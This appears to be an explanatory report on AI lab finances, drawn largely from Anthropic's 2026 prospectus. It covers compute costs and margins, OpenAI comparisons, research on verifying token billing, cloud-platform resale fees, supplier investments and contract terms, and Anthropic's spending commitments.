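Anthropic's accounts are better evidence on closed models than any outside estimate, but press reports of them conflict. The company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports $2.4 billion for serving tokens to customers and another $9.7 billion for research computing and infrastructure, which would total $12.1 billion. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites the prospectus for a total of $8.945 billion for all computing and infrastructure.

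The lower total, $8.945 billion, is almost certainly right, because it fits the prospectus's quarterly figures. Computing costs rose 64% between the first and second quarters, according to *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026). That growth implies about $3.4 billion in the first quarter and $5.6 billion in the second. The latter matches the second-quarter figure in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). The $9.7 billion is larger than the total computing cost, so it must include other expenses. It is probably Anthropic's entire research and development expense, including researchers' pay.

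On that reading, Anthropic spent about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers, 60 cents on research and development, and 30 cents on everything else, such as sales and administration. The total is slightly more than a dollar, which is consistent with the $693 million operating loss that EconoTimes reports. Of the 55 cents spent on computing, at most 15 went to serving customers, and the other 40 or more presumably went mainly to research and training.

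These are company-wide averages. About 80% of the revenue came from business customers who pay by use, by Kahn's account, and much of the rest came from subscriptions. The heaviest subscribers may cost more to serve than they pay. If the average applied to Opus 4.5's $25 output price, serving a million tokens would cost at most about $3.70. But Anthropic does not disclose how many tokens it sells or what each one costs. Strauss and O'Reilly criticize this, pointing out that American oil producers have to report their volumes, average prices and production costs using common definitions.

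The 15 cents correspond to the margin in the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. A year earlier, the margin was around 12%. Kahn reports that serving costs rose 135% over the year, which puts them at about $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025, when revenue was $1.16 billion. Revenue grew fourteenfold over the same period.

An improvement that large could come from faster software, fuller servers, better chips or customers moving to products with higher markups. A change in how Anthropic divides its computing bill between customers and research could also contribute. Token volumes would help to separate these explanations. The total computing bill is harder to shift by reclassification, and it shows the same direction until the middle of 2026:

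| Quarter | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | $0.38 billion | $0.94 billion | $0.40 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $0.79 billion | $1.39 billion | $0.57 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.8 billion | $1.73 |

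Several of these entries are calculated from the half-year totals and from growth rates given by Parekh and by Strauss and O'Reilly. Tully gives both 67 cents and a ratio of 0.69 for the last quarter of 2025, but the difference is too small to affect the trend.

The third-quarter fall came as Anthropic spent $5 billion, about half its computing bill for the quarter, on short-term computing at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. Anthropic typically orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so when demand exceeds its plans, it has to rent the rest in the same tight market as everyone else.

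Future figures will be harder to compare with these. Anthropic used to buy computing mostly as a service and recorded the expense as the capacity became available. It is now leasing more equipment, including through $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom. Strauss and O'Reilly explain that the accounts treat such leases more like investments, with the cost spread over time. Part of each lease payment normally counts as interest, and that part would be excluded from operating costs.

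### OpenAI's margins

The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's 2025 accounts public, and the *Financial Times* verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's revenue as $13.07 billion and its costs as $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Microsoft received close to half of that $34 billion and about 81% of the direct cost of serving customers. Some of the money was a share of OpenAI's sales rather than rent for computers.

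A rough comparison based on the cloud bills that Epoch AI used for its chip estimates suggests that OpenAI was probably spending less on computing per dollar of revenue than Anthropic as recently as 2025. OpenAI's bill was $16.3 billion, or $1.25 for each dollar of 2025 revenue. Anthropic's bill was 42% as large, or about $1.49 for each dollar of its revenue. These figures make Anthropic's spending look somewhat lower relative to OpenAI's than it was, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms as revenue and OpenAI did not.

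OpenAI also charged its paying users well above what it cost to serve them. The Information reported in December 2025 that OpenAI kept about 70% of the revenue from these users after the cost of running the models, up from 52% at the end of 2024. That measure excludes the cost of serving the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT for free, so OpenAI's markup on paid tokens is a weaker guide to its whole business than Anthropic's is.

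### How a lab can mark up tokens and still lose money

The markup compares a token's price with the cost of producing it. A lab also has to pay for the model's training, for research that leads nowhere, and for servers that arrive before the customers do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, illustrated this in a 2025 interview with round numbers. Suppose a lab trains a model for $100 million and sells $200 million of its use the next year. If it spends $1 billion on a successor in that second year, it loses $800 million, even though the first model earned back twice what it cost. (The example ignores the cost of serving.)

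This is a fair description of a growing lab, but it's only reassuring if the next model also pays for itself. Labs also have little choice about training new models, because customers can leave for a better one with little or no notice. A lab that stopped training would look very profitable for a while and then lose its customers. Some of the 60 cents that Anthropic spends on research is therefore better understood as a cost of keeping its current revenue.

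Anthropic's results for the first half of 2026 look very different depending on what one counts:

| Measure, first half of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| Revenue minus the cost of serving customers | about +$13.9 billion |
| Cash from operations | +$3.9 billion |
| Adjusted operating income, which leaves out employees' share awards and other items | +$1.6 billion |
| Operating income | −$0.7 billion |
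| Net income | −$80.7 billion |

The last figure is mostly an accounting effect. Investors had lent Anthropic money through notes that convert into shares, and when the shares rose in value, Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss, though no cash left the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the company profitable based on its cash flow. The operating loss seems a better measure of whether token sales cover Anthropic's costs, because it includes share awards, which are a real part of staff pay. By that measure, Anthropic was close to breaking even. It made $974 million in the second quarter and lost $567 million in the third, when short-term computing and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations with shares raised its costs.

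Strauss and O'Reilly compare the business to an airline, which pays for its aircraft whether or not the seats are full. When a lab has spare capacity under contract, an extra million tokens costs it almost nothing, so nearly the whole price is profit and the lab has a strong reason to promote products that use a lot of tokens. Once the capacity is full, each extra token displaces research or requires expensive short-term rentals, so the incentive weakens. It can return as the lab grows and new capacity arrives. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, considers it possible that demand for Anthropic's products is nearing saturation, in which case Anthropic would have much more spare capacity to sell.

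### What buyers cannot check

When a customer buys tokens, the seller counts them, and only the seller sees which model produced them. A dishonest seller can therefore overcharge by overstating the count or by using a cheaper model than the one the customer paid for.

The same text can have different token counts, because a model can produce it from different sequences of tokens. "Computing" might be one token or three: "com", "put" and "ing". In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) studied a seller that reports a longer sequence than the one its model wrote. Finding the most profitable false sequence that still looks plausible is computationally hard, but they built a quick method for finding one that raises the bill substantially without arousing suspicion. They also proved that charging by the character removes the incentive to misreport, since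 a customer can count characters.

Sellers can overcount tokens more easily when a model's reasoning is hidden. Many models write long working notes before they answer. Labs charge for these notes as output but often show the customer only a summary or nothing, so the customer can't check the count. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the seller commit to a kind of digital fingerprint of the hidden tokens, which an auditor could use to check their number and whether they relate to the question. The system caught inflated counts in up to 94.7% of cases, but it works only if sellers agree to take part.

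A seller can also substitute a cheaper model or a compressed copy of the one the customer chose. If the host of the 70-billion-parameter model stored each parameter in half a byte, the server would read only 35 gigabytes of parameters at each step. With 64 short conversations, the best-case cost would fall from $0.36 to $0.25 per million tokens. The answers might get slightly worse, but few customers would notice from reading them.

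*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) sent the same prompts to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and statistically compared their answers with those from the parameters Meta had released. Eleven of the 31 gave a different pattern of answers, so customers who order the same model by name may get different products. This doesn't prove that the hosts meant to deceive anyone, since compressing a model can be a disclosed choice and software bugs can have the same effect.

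The test needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison, so outsiders can't use it on Claude or GPT. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that even with a copy, tests based on text alone struggle to detect compressed versions, or a seller that substitutes another model for only some requests. The paper suggests running models on secure hardware that can certify which software is running, though the customer would still depend on the seller to install the hardware.

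None of these studies found a leading lab padding its bills or secretly swapping its models. A lab with large business customers would risk lawsuits and damage to its reputation by doing either, and those customers can compare their total spending with the work they get done. But a lab can openly raise its effective price without changing its list price per token, by changing how it divides text into tokens or by training a model to reason at greater length.

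## What do cloud platforms gain and control when they resell a lab's models?

Anthropic sells Claude directly and through the three largest cloud providers, on Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI) and Microsoft's Foundry. Each service offers models from several developers, which customers can use through their existing cloud accounts. In May 2026, Amazon and Microsoft sold Claude and OpenAI's models, Google sold Claude and its own Gemini, and no platform offered all three model families, according to *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag*, another SemiAnalysis report (Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026).

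### Who sells, who bills and who sees the data

"Resale" is a slightly loose word here, because Anthropic is legally the seller on Amazon's Bedrock. It sets the price, and customers use Claude under its terms. 星島日報's *Anthropic依賴三大巨頭* (2026) says that in sales through all three clouds, the provider bills the customer, deducts its fee and passes on the rest. Amazon's role is similar to an app store's, except that Amazon also runs the model in its data centres.

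Amazon therefore earns money from each sale in two ways. It charges for the computing, much as it would if it rented out the chips, and it takes a share of the sale. Ontiveros and colleagues attribute Bedrock's high profit margins to that share.

Cloud platforms differ in who can see customers' data. Amazon said in its 2025 Bedrock documentation that model developers could not see customers' prompts or the models' answers. When Claude arrived on Microsoft's Foundry in late 2025, Anthropic ran the model and processed the requests, while Microsoft handled access and billing. An insurer using Claude for confidential claims could therefore be entrusting its data to Amazon on Bedrock and to Anthropic on Foundry.

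### Nearly half of Anthropic's sales

Sales through cloud platforms grew from a small part of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to nearly half in 2025. The amounts below are each share multiplied by that period's revenue.

| Period | Share of Anthropic's revenue | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11% | $5 million |
| 2024 | 32% | $124 million |
| 2025 | 47% | $2.16 billion |
| First half of 2026 | 48% | $7.8 billion |
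| First nine months of 2026 | 44% | $14.6 billion |

The last share comes from the final prospectus, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). It implies that the platforms' share fell to about 40% in the third quarter, so Anthropic's direct sales must have grown faster than its sales through the clouds. One quarter is weak evidence of a trend, but Anthropic has a good reason to want sales to keep shifting this way, because it pays no resale fee on a direct sale.

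Amazon seems to have gained the most from these sales. Ontiveros and colleagues estimated in May 2026 that Bedrock was bringing Amazon $5.5 billion a year, with at least 80% to 90% of its customers using Anthropic's models. They estimated that Bedrock made up only 4% of the cloud division's revenue in the first quarter but accounted for 30% of the division's gross profit growth over the year. They also put the operating margin on Claude sales through Bedrock at about 55%, well above the margin cloud providers earn on renting out chips.

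These are estimates by a firm that sells its financial model to investors, and Amazon doesn't publish the figures that would confirm them. The higher margin also comes with more risk, because Bedrock's customers pay only for what they use, unlike a lab that has committed to a minimum spend.

### What the platform keeps from each dollar

Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid Amazon and Google about $351 million in resale fees for 2025, or 16 cents per dollar of sales through their platforms (relayed by 龙). PYMNTS's *Anthropic Set to Pay Cloud Partners $80 Billion Through 2029* (2026), summarising an article in The Information, gives a different figure. It cites people familiar with Anthropic's finances, who said that Amazon had taken roughly half of the gross profit on Claude sales through its cloud. Gross profit here is revenue from those sales minus the cost of running Claude on Amazon's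 servers.

The two figures are compatible, because one is a fraction of the price and the other a fraction of the profit:

fee per dollar of sales = s × (1 − c)

Here s is the platform's share of gross profit, and c is the cost of serving the customer per dollar of sales. If s is one half and the fee is 16 cents per dollar, gross profit must have been about 32 cents and serving costs about 68 cents. That is plausible for 2025. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's gross margin on inference was 38% that year, which would imply a fee of 19 cents.

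This kind of fee rises as a lab's costs fall. The table compares it with a flat 16% fee on $100 of sales.

| Cost of serving | Gross profit | Platform's half | Lab keeps after splitting the profit | Lab keeps after a flat 16% fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $68 | $32 | $16 | $16 | $16 |
| $50 | $50 | $25 | $25 | $34 |
| $35 | $65 | $32.50 | $32.50 | $49 |
| $15 | $85 | $42.50 | $42.50 | $69 |

*Anthropic Spends $2.7 Billion On Channel Partners Ahead Of IPO* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Anthropic's payments to channel partners, the companies that help sell its models, rose by $2.7 billion between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Its headline gives the increase as the total, but the two differ by at most $120 million, which was Anthropic's entire sales, marketing and partnerships budget in the first half of 2025. Haranas also writes that the 2026 budget excludes spending on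 cloud providers such as Amazon and Google, but this is probably true only of rent for computers, since Reuters found the resale fees in this part of the accounts.

Dividing the $2.7 billion by the $7.8 billion of platform sales gives about 35 cents per dollar, more than twice the 2025 rate. The true rate may be somewhat lower, because some of the fees could have gone to consultancies and other partners. The rate was also much lower in 2024. Anthropic's channel fees rose by $341 million in 2025, so if Reuters' total is right, they were only about $10 million in 2024, or 8 cents per dollar of platform sales. PYMNTS reports just $1.3 million, or about one cent per dollar. Either figure is consistent with a profit split, because Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that Anthropic spent far more on serving customers that year than it earned from them.

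Anthropic's explanation to investors is also consistent with this. It said that these expenses might vary as a share of revenue, depending on its distribution terms and the cost of delivering its service. A simple percentage of sales wouldn't depend on the cost of delivery.

But an even split of profits can't explain all of the 2026 fees. If 35 cents were half of the gross profit, serving costs would have been 30 cents per dollar, or more than $2.3 billion on sales through the platforms. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving all its customers, so almost nothing would have been left for serving the $8.5 billion of direct sales. If both kinds of sale cost the same 15 cents per dollar to serve, the platforms' average share of gross profit was closer to 40%.

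Different contracts could easily explain the gap. The report of an even split concerned only Amazon, while Reuters' 16-cent figure covered Amazon and Google, and the 2026 fees include Microsoft. Ontiveros and colleagues also describe Amazon's contract differently, as a computing charge plus a share of revenue, with extra terms that apply when sales pass certain levels. Under such a contract, the average fee could rise just because sales grew.

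The increase seems to have surprised Anthropic. PYMNTS reports that the company had forecast about $1.9 billion in fees for all of 2026 but passed that amount in six months.

At 2026 rates, Anthropic would keep about $85 of a $100 direct sale after serving costs, but about $50 if the same sale went through a platform. The platform gains from every extra dollar its customers spend on Claude, so resale gives a cloud provider a more direct interest in heavy token use than a minimum-spend commitment does. Resale also gives the provider an interest in high token prices, because its fee falls if a price cut doesn't bring in enough extra sales.

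### One sale, two revenue figures

Anthropic records the whole price of a sale through a cloud platform as revenue, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. The accounting depends on whether the lab is the "principal", which provides the product, or an "agent", which helps someone else provide it.

*OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) cites accounting professor Francine McKenna, who says the choice between the two accounting methods depends on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product. Both methods comply with American accounting rules.

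Anthropic has a reasonable case for recording the full price, because it sets the price and is the seller under Bedrock's terms. OpenAI also had a reasonable case for its method. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) explains that OpenAI treated Microsoft as the main provider in sales on Microsoft's cloud. Since Microsoft also paid for the computing, OpenAI's 20% share of those sales isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's revenue.

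The choice doesn't change a company's profit, but it changes other figures that investors watch. Subtracting the fees would have lowered Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 from $16.3 billion to about $13.5 billion, and its growth over the year from fourteenfold to roughly twelvefold. Anthropic counts the fees as a marketing expense, so they don't reduce its widely reported 85% margin. Counting them as a cost of sales would bring the margin to just under 70%.

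OpenAI objected to Anthropic's method before using a version of it. In June 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had told its investors and employees that the method inflated Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replied that it was the principal in these sales and had followed established rules.

In September, Axios and other outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) was $70 billion. On 8 October, Mills reported that the real figure was $50 billion. The $70 billion counted partner sales in full, in an attempt to give investors the number they wanted for comparison with Anthropic's. The *Financial Times* found a figure close to $50 billion for the end of September in documents that OpenAI had shared with its backers, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*. Shares in AI companies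 fell on the news, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*.

For a few weeks, the publicly reported figure for OpenAI's revenue was 40% too high by OpenAI's own accounting method. The adjustment may have been defensible in an investor document that explained it, but the number reached the news without the explanation. If the extra $20 billion included Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models, it counted spending from which OpenAI had received nothing since April.

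This is a well-documented case of resale affecting a number that a lab promotes. It isn't evidence that a cloud provider asked for the higher number. According to Mills, the pressure came from investors comparing two rivals.

### What the platform controls

Anthropic's prospectus lists several ways the cloud providers could use their position against the company. The final version, as quoted by Lichtenberg, describes the conflicts of interest from the cloud providers' overlapping roles as "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

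The prospectus warns that cloud providers might promote their own models ahead of Claude. A platform decides which model its customers see first, which its salespeople recommend and which its own software uses by default. Google has the clearest reason to favour its own model, because it keeps the whole price of a Gemini sale but gets only the computing charge and the fee on a Claude sale.

A platform also affects when a new model reaches its customers, because someone has to adapt the model to the platform's chips and software. Ontiveros and colleagues say this usually takes days for Trainium, which handled more than half of Bedrock's tokens by late 2025. A short delay is a minor problem, but a platform that adapted one lab's models last could reduce that lab's sales, since customers often switch when a better model appears.

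Capacity may give providers more control. A lab can't sell more tokens through a platform than the platform's accelerators can produce. According to the prospectus, providers may prioritize their own needs or those of other customers, including Anthropic competitors they have invested in. In a shortage, a provider could do this without breaking any promise to sell Claude, and customers would get slower answers or lower usage limits.

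The platforms also collect and temporarily hold much of Anthropic's money. Customers owed Anthropic $909 million at the end of 2025, and Amazon and Google were responsible for collecting 60% of it, up from 42% a year earlier. Anthropic warned that a dispute or delay could hurt its cash flow even where it had its own contract with the customer.

Finally, providers could use what they can see of Anthropic's prices and terms. According to the prospectus, they may also learn things about Anthropic's operations that help them compete with it. A provider that knows which customers are spending more on Claude, and at what discount, can better choose which customers to offer its own model.

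Anthropic also presents the arrangement as an advantage. The three clouds already have contracts and sales staff at a huge number of companies, and Anthropic says that no single organisation could easily match that reach. A lab also gets computing for these sales without a long contract, though Ontiveros and colleagues note that it pays more for that flexibility. Anthropic's platform sales in the first half of 2026 were more than three times those of the whole of 2025, which suggests that the benefit is real.

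Amazon would also hurt itself by hiding Anthropic's models. If nearly all of Bedrock's customers use them, some would leave for Google or Microsoft, and Amazon would lose both the fee and the rent. But OpenAI's arrival on Bedrock has given Amazon another leading model to recommend. Anthropic would find it hard to leave a provider altogether. It says that moving its computing to another cloud would take a lot of time and money and might make its models run less efficiently. The platforms' power over Anthropic is therefore probably strongest in small decisions that outsiders would struggle to detect, such as which model a salesperson mentions first.

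### Why customers stay with one cloud

A customer that wants Claude can buy it elsewhere within minutes, but three things make the platform it already uses more attractive.

The first is the spending discount, which large companies often get by promising to spend a certain amount with a cloud provider. Suppose an insurer has promised Amazon $10 million this year but otherwise needs only $9 million of its services. If Claude counts towards the promise, the insurer can buy $1 million of it on Bedrock with money it would owe Amazon anyway. Buying it directly from Anthropic would cost an extra $1 million.

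Data transfer fees are a small obstacle to sending text to a model outside the cloud where the text is stored. Amazon has long charged small users about 9 cents for each gigabyte they move out of its cloud. A million tokens of English text is about 4 megabytes, so sending it would cost less than a twentieth of a cent, compared with $5 to process it as input with Claude Opus 4.5. The fees matter much more when a customer wants to move all the data the model uses. A petabyte of stored documents and images would cost $90,000 to move at that rate, although large users pay less.

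Technical differences can be the most expensive to overcome. Each cloud has its own system for controlling which employees and programs can read which files, and its own tools for building AI agents. A program that only sends text to Claude is easy to move, but an agent that searches the insurer's records, updates its databases and keeps logs for auditors may need months of work and a new security review.

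These obstacles tie the customer to the cloud much more than to the lab. An insurer on Bedrock can replace Claude with an OpenAI model and keep the same bill and discount, and most of the same security arrangements. Most of Anthropic's large customers have no long-term contract with it, 龙 reports, so the platform may well keep a customer that the lab loses.

### British and European rules on switching

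The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished an investigation of the cloud market in July 2025. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of British spending on basic cloud infrastructure, and that fewer than 1% of customers changed provider each year. It concluded that data transfer fees and technical barriers harm competition, and that Microsoft's licensing terms do too, because they make Microsoft's software more expensive to run on a rival's cloud. It found that spending discounts had not been shown to harm competition.

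The investigators recommended that the CMA consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let the regulator set specific rules for each company. Microsoft objected that the cloud market had never been so dynamic and competitive, and Amazon called the proposed action unwarranted. AI has brought neoclouds and large new investments into the market, which supports the companies' case, but it also gives customers who want to use a model next to their existing data another reason to stay with the provider that holds it.

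The EU instead set general rules in its Data Act, which has applied since September 2025. The Act lets customers leave a cloud provider with no more than two months' notice and normally gives the provider 30 days to complete the move. Providers may charge no more than their own costs for the transfer, and from 12 January 2027 they may charge nothing. Even then, a provider can pass on the cost of moving data between clouds that a customer uses side by side. In response, before the Act took effect, Google made these transfers free for customers in the EU and the UK, Microsoft offered them at cost to customers in the EU, and Amazon offered reduced rates on request.

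Free transfers would remove the insurer's $90,000 bill, but it would still have to rebuild its agent and would lose its discount by spending less with Amazon. The Data Act protects the cloud's customers but not the labs that sell through the cloud. It doesn't require a platform to offer a lab's model, to give that model a fair share of scarce chips or to limit the resale fee.

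## What have cloud providers invested in AI labs, and on what terms?

Labs pay cloud providers far more in rent than in resale fees, and several suppliers have invested in the labs that rent from them. The table lists the main ties. The Anthropic figures come mostly from its final prospectus of November 2026, as reported by Lichtenberg, Cape Fear Advisors and Zinner. OpenAI has filed no prospectus, so its figures come from company announcements and from AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a tally of signed computing contracts.

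| Supplier and lab | Stake in the lab | Money paid in | Money still promised | What the lab has agreed to buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | 14.6% | About $18 billion | Up to $15 billion | At least $110.0 billion by April 2036 |
| Google and Anthropic | 13.4% | About $33 billion | Up to $10 billion | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | Not disclosed | At least $1 billion | Up to $5 billion agreed in 2025, some of it perhaps already paid | At least $47.2 billion by June 2033 |
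| Broadcom and Anthropic | 0.1% | $1 billion | Up to $42 billion in loans to cover rent | About $125.2 billion of rent over five years |
| SpaceX and Anthropic | None disclosed | None disclosed | None disclosed | Up to $120.5 billion into 2029, with early exits |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | About 27% in October 2025 | $11.6 billion by September 2025 | $1.4 billion | $250 billion |
| Amazon and OpenAI | About 2% | $15 billion | Up to $35 billion, on conditions | About $138 billion |
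| Oracle and OpenAI | None disclosed | None disclosed | None disclosed | About $300 billion |

Microsoft's share of OpenAI has shrunk since October 2025 because OpenAI has sold more shares. The figure for Amazon's share of OpenAI is a rough estimate, based on the first $15 billion Amazon agreed to pay in February 2026 and OpenAI's valuation of about $850 billion in that funding round. In April, Axios reported that Amazon might invest up to $20 billion more in Anthropic, not $15 billion. Amazon has probably paid one $5 billion instalment since then, which would explain the difference and fit its total of $18 billion.

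Headline figures for these investments also overlap. When Anthropic went public, seven companies bought $26.0 billion of its shares in a private sale at the public price: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC (Anthropic, 2026). All seven sell Anthropic chips or computing, or make parts for companies that do. But Google and AMD had already promised $12.5 billion of this money (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Google's $10 billion purchase halved the $20 billion that Anthropic could still request from it. Nvidia's $10 billion may not be new either. Nvidia had announced a deal to invest up to that amount a year earlier, and Cape Fear Advisors suspect it is the same money. If so, no more than $3.5 billion of the $26.0 billion was new.

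### Terms that give suppliers leverage

Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon set a minimum spend, and Anthropic must pay any shortfall. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) calculates that Amazon's minimum averages $11.0 billion a year over the contract. If the contract measured spending yearly and Anthropic used only $8 billion of Amazon's computing, it would owe another $3 billion for computing it hadn't used. Anthropic can end its contract with Google, Amazon or Microsoft only if that supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the problem, though it can also drop blocks of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver.

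A minimum spending commitment weakens a lab's threat to switch cloud providers. Until Anthropic has used the computing it has committed to buy from Amazon, moving work to another cloud means paying twice, so a rival would have to offer its computing almost free. The commitment gives Amazon less power over Anthropic's other decisions, because Amazon has also committed to supply the capacity and can't withdraw it whenever Anthropic does something Amazon dislikes.

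The money that Amazon and Google have promised but not yet paid gives them another kind of leverage over Anthropic. According to Zinner, Amazon pays the rest of its investment in $5 billion installments as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. Google's payments depend partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months, and Google may delay them if Anthropic misses the target. Anthropic says it has always exceeded these targets. Outsiders can't judge how demanding they are because Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets and the capacity units in the published contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

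These targets reward Anthropic for selling more and for using more of its investors' computing. None of the targets described in published accounts concerns research or public statements. The targets have probably also had less influence on Anthropic since the listing, because it expects to keep about $117 billion from it and can afford to wait for a $5 billion instalment.

Amazon also holds earlier interest-free loans to Anthropic worth $6.2 billion, which it can convert into shares. If a loan comes due before Amazon converts it, Amazon may collect it by set-off, which means keeping money it owes Anthropic under their commercial contracts. For example, if Amazon had collected $2 billion from Claude customers on Anthropic's behalf, it could keep that money and reduce the loan by the same amount.

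Amazon now has almost no reason to demand repayment of its loans, though doing so would be a serious threat to a lab short of cash. The loans convert at about $3.37 a share, and Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83. Cape Fear Advisors values the shares Amazon could claim for its $6.2 billion at about $152.8 billion. Amazon would give up most of that if it asked for the money back.

SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic are much easier to leave. In May 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* reported that Anthropic would pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and that either company could end the deal on 90 days' notice. By October, they had expanded the arrangement to about $3.1 billion a month, and neither could cancel before January or March 2027, depending on the contract. After that, either can again leave on 90 days' notice.

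A short notice period helps whichever side can replace the other faster. In a glut, Anthropic could threaten to leave unless SpaceX lowers the rent, and the approaching exit dates may be one reason SpaceX cut its price in November. SpaceX could threaten to rent the machines to someone else in a shortage, and Anthropic would struggle to replace a large data centre in three months because it usually orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. SpaceX also has a competitive motive to do this, since it makes the rival Grok models. Of the contracts in the table, this one seems to give the supplier the quickest way to punish a lab, at least when chips are scarce.

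### Terms that limit it

Amazon's and Google's non-voting shares in Anthropic are Class N shares, which are held mainly by "strategic business partners", according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). They have the same claim on profits as ordinary shares and generally convert to voting shares when the owner sells them to an unrelated buyer. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, and a separate body of trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors. Amazon could buy many more shares without gaining a board seat.

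Even without votes, Amazon could influence Anthropic through its ability to sell its shares. It holds 1.94 billion, about 1.7 times as many as in the public offering, so even a rumour that it planned to sell could lower the price. Anthropic pays its employees partly in shares and may want to sell more shares itself, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with Amazon. But a lower price would also reduce the value of Amazon's own holding.

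Ownership caps limit Amazon to 12% of Anthropic and Google to 14.99%, though either investor can waive its own cap. Amazon has not waived its cap but owns 14.6% of the shares outstanding, because the cap is presumably calculated from a wider count that includes shares Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. Amazon's holding is 12% of about 16.1 billion shares, and Anthropic had 13.2 billion outstanding after the listing. Without the cap, Amazon could convert the rest of its loans and own 23.6%.

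Having several suppliers may be Anthropic's best protection against influence from any one of them. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) described Amazon as its primary cloud provider and listed several others. No supplier in the table accounts for more than about 14% of Anthropic's total committed spending. If one tried to influence a research paper, Anthropic could place its next order with another, though it would still be bound by its existing order.

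However, Anthropic's suppliers are less separate than they appear in the table. Broadcom helps Google make the TPU, and Cape Fear Advisors describes a financing company that buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that company's debt, which totals about $35 billion. Anthropic has also agreed to buy more TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031, some of it from Google. A dispute with Google could therefore affect more of Anthropic's computing than the Google contract covers.

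As Zinner notes, none of these terms shows that a supplier has used its rights to put pressure on Anthropic.

### How much has Anthropic committed to spend?

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments differ by more than $600 billion, mostly because they cover different things, but also because the filings changed during the autumn. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) gives the total from the 2 November amendment, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the one from 10 November.

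| Total | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $276.2 billion | Minimum spending with Google, Amazon and Microsoft only | Sean |
| $389.9 billion | Slightly older minimums for those three, plus the most Anthropic could pay SpaceX | Kahn |
| $475 billion | Cloud purchases from the main partners, including smaller ones such as Nscale and Lambda | Kahn |
| $750 billion | Those purchases plus leases of chips | Kahn |
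| About $800 billion | A rounded estimate from the October filing | Mowshowitz |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, 2 November | Rijo |
| $900.9 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, 10 November | EconoTimes |

The last figure is the best estimate of how much Anthropic has signed for, and the final prospectus also puts the total at roughly $900 billion. Anthropic is not committed to paying all of it, because the total includes contracts it can end early, such as SpaceX's. The total also leaves out the extra TPU capacity Anthropic expects to buy for 2028 to 2031. Anthropic expects that capacity to cost $125 billion to $150 billion, which would bring the total above $1 trillion.

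AIStockWire classed $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable and another $218 billion as partly cancelable. Its total for Anthropic, $671.5 billion, is lower than the prospectus's, so it must have missed some contracts. If Anthropic stopped growing now, it would therefore probably owe between $440 billion and $900 billion.

Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion in the year after September 2026 and expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all of the rest falls between 2031 and 2045.

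### How Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their deal

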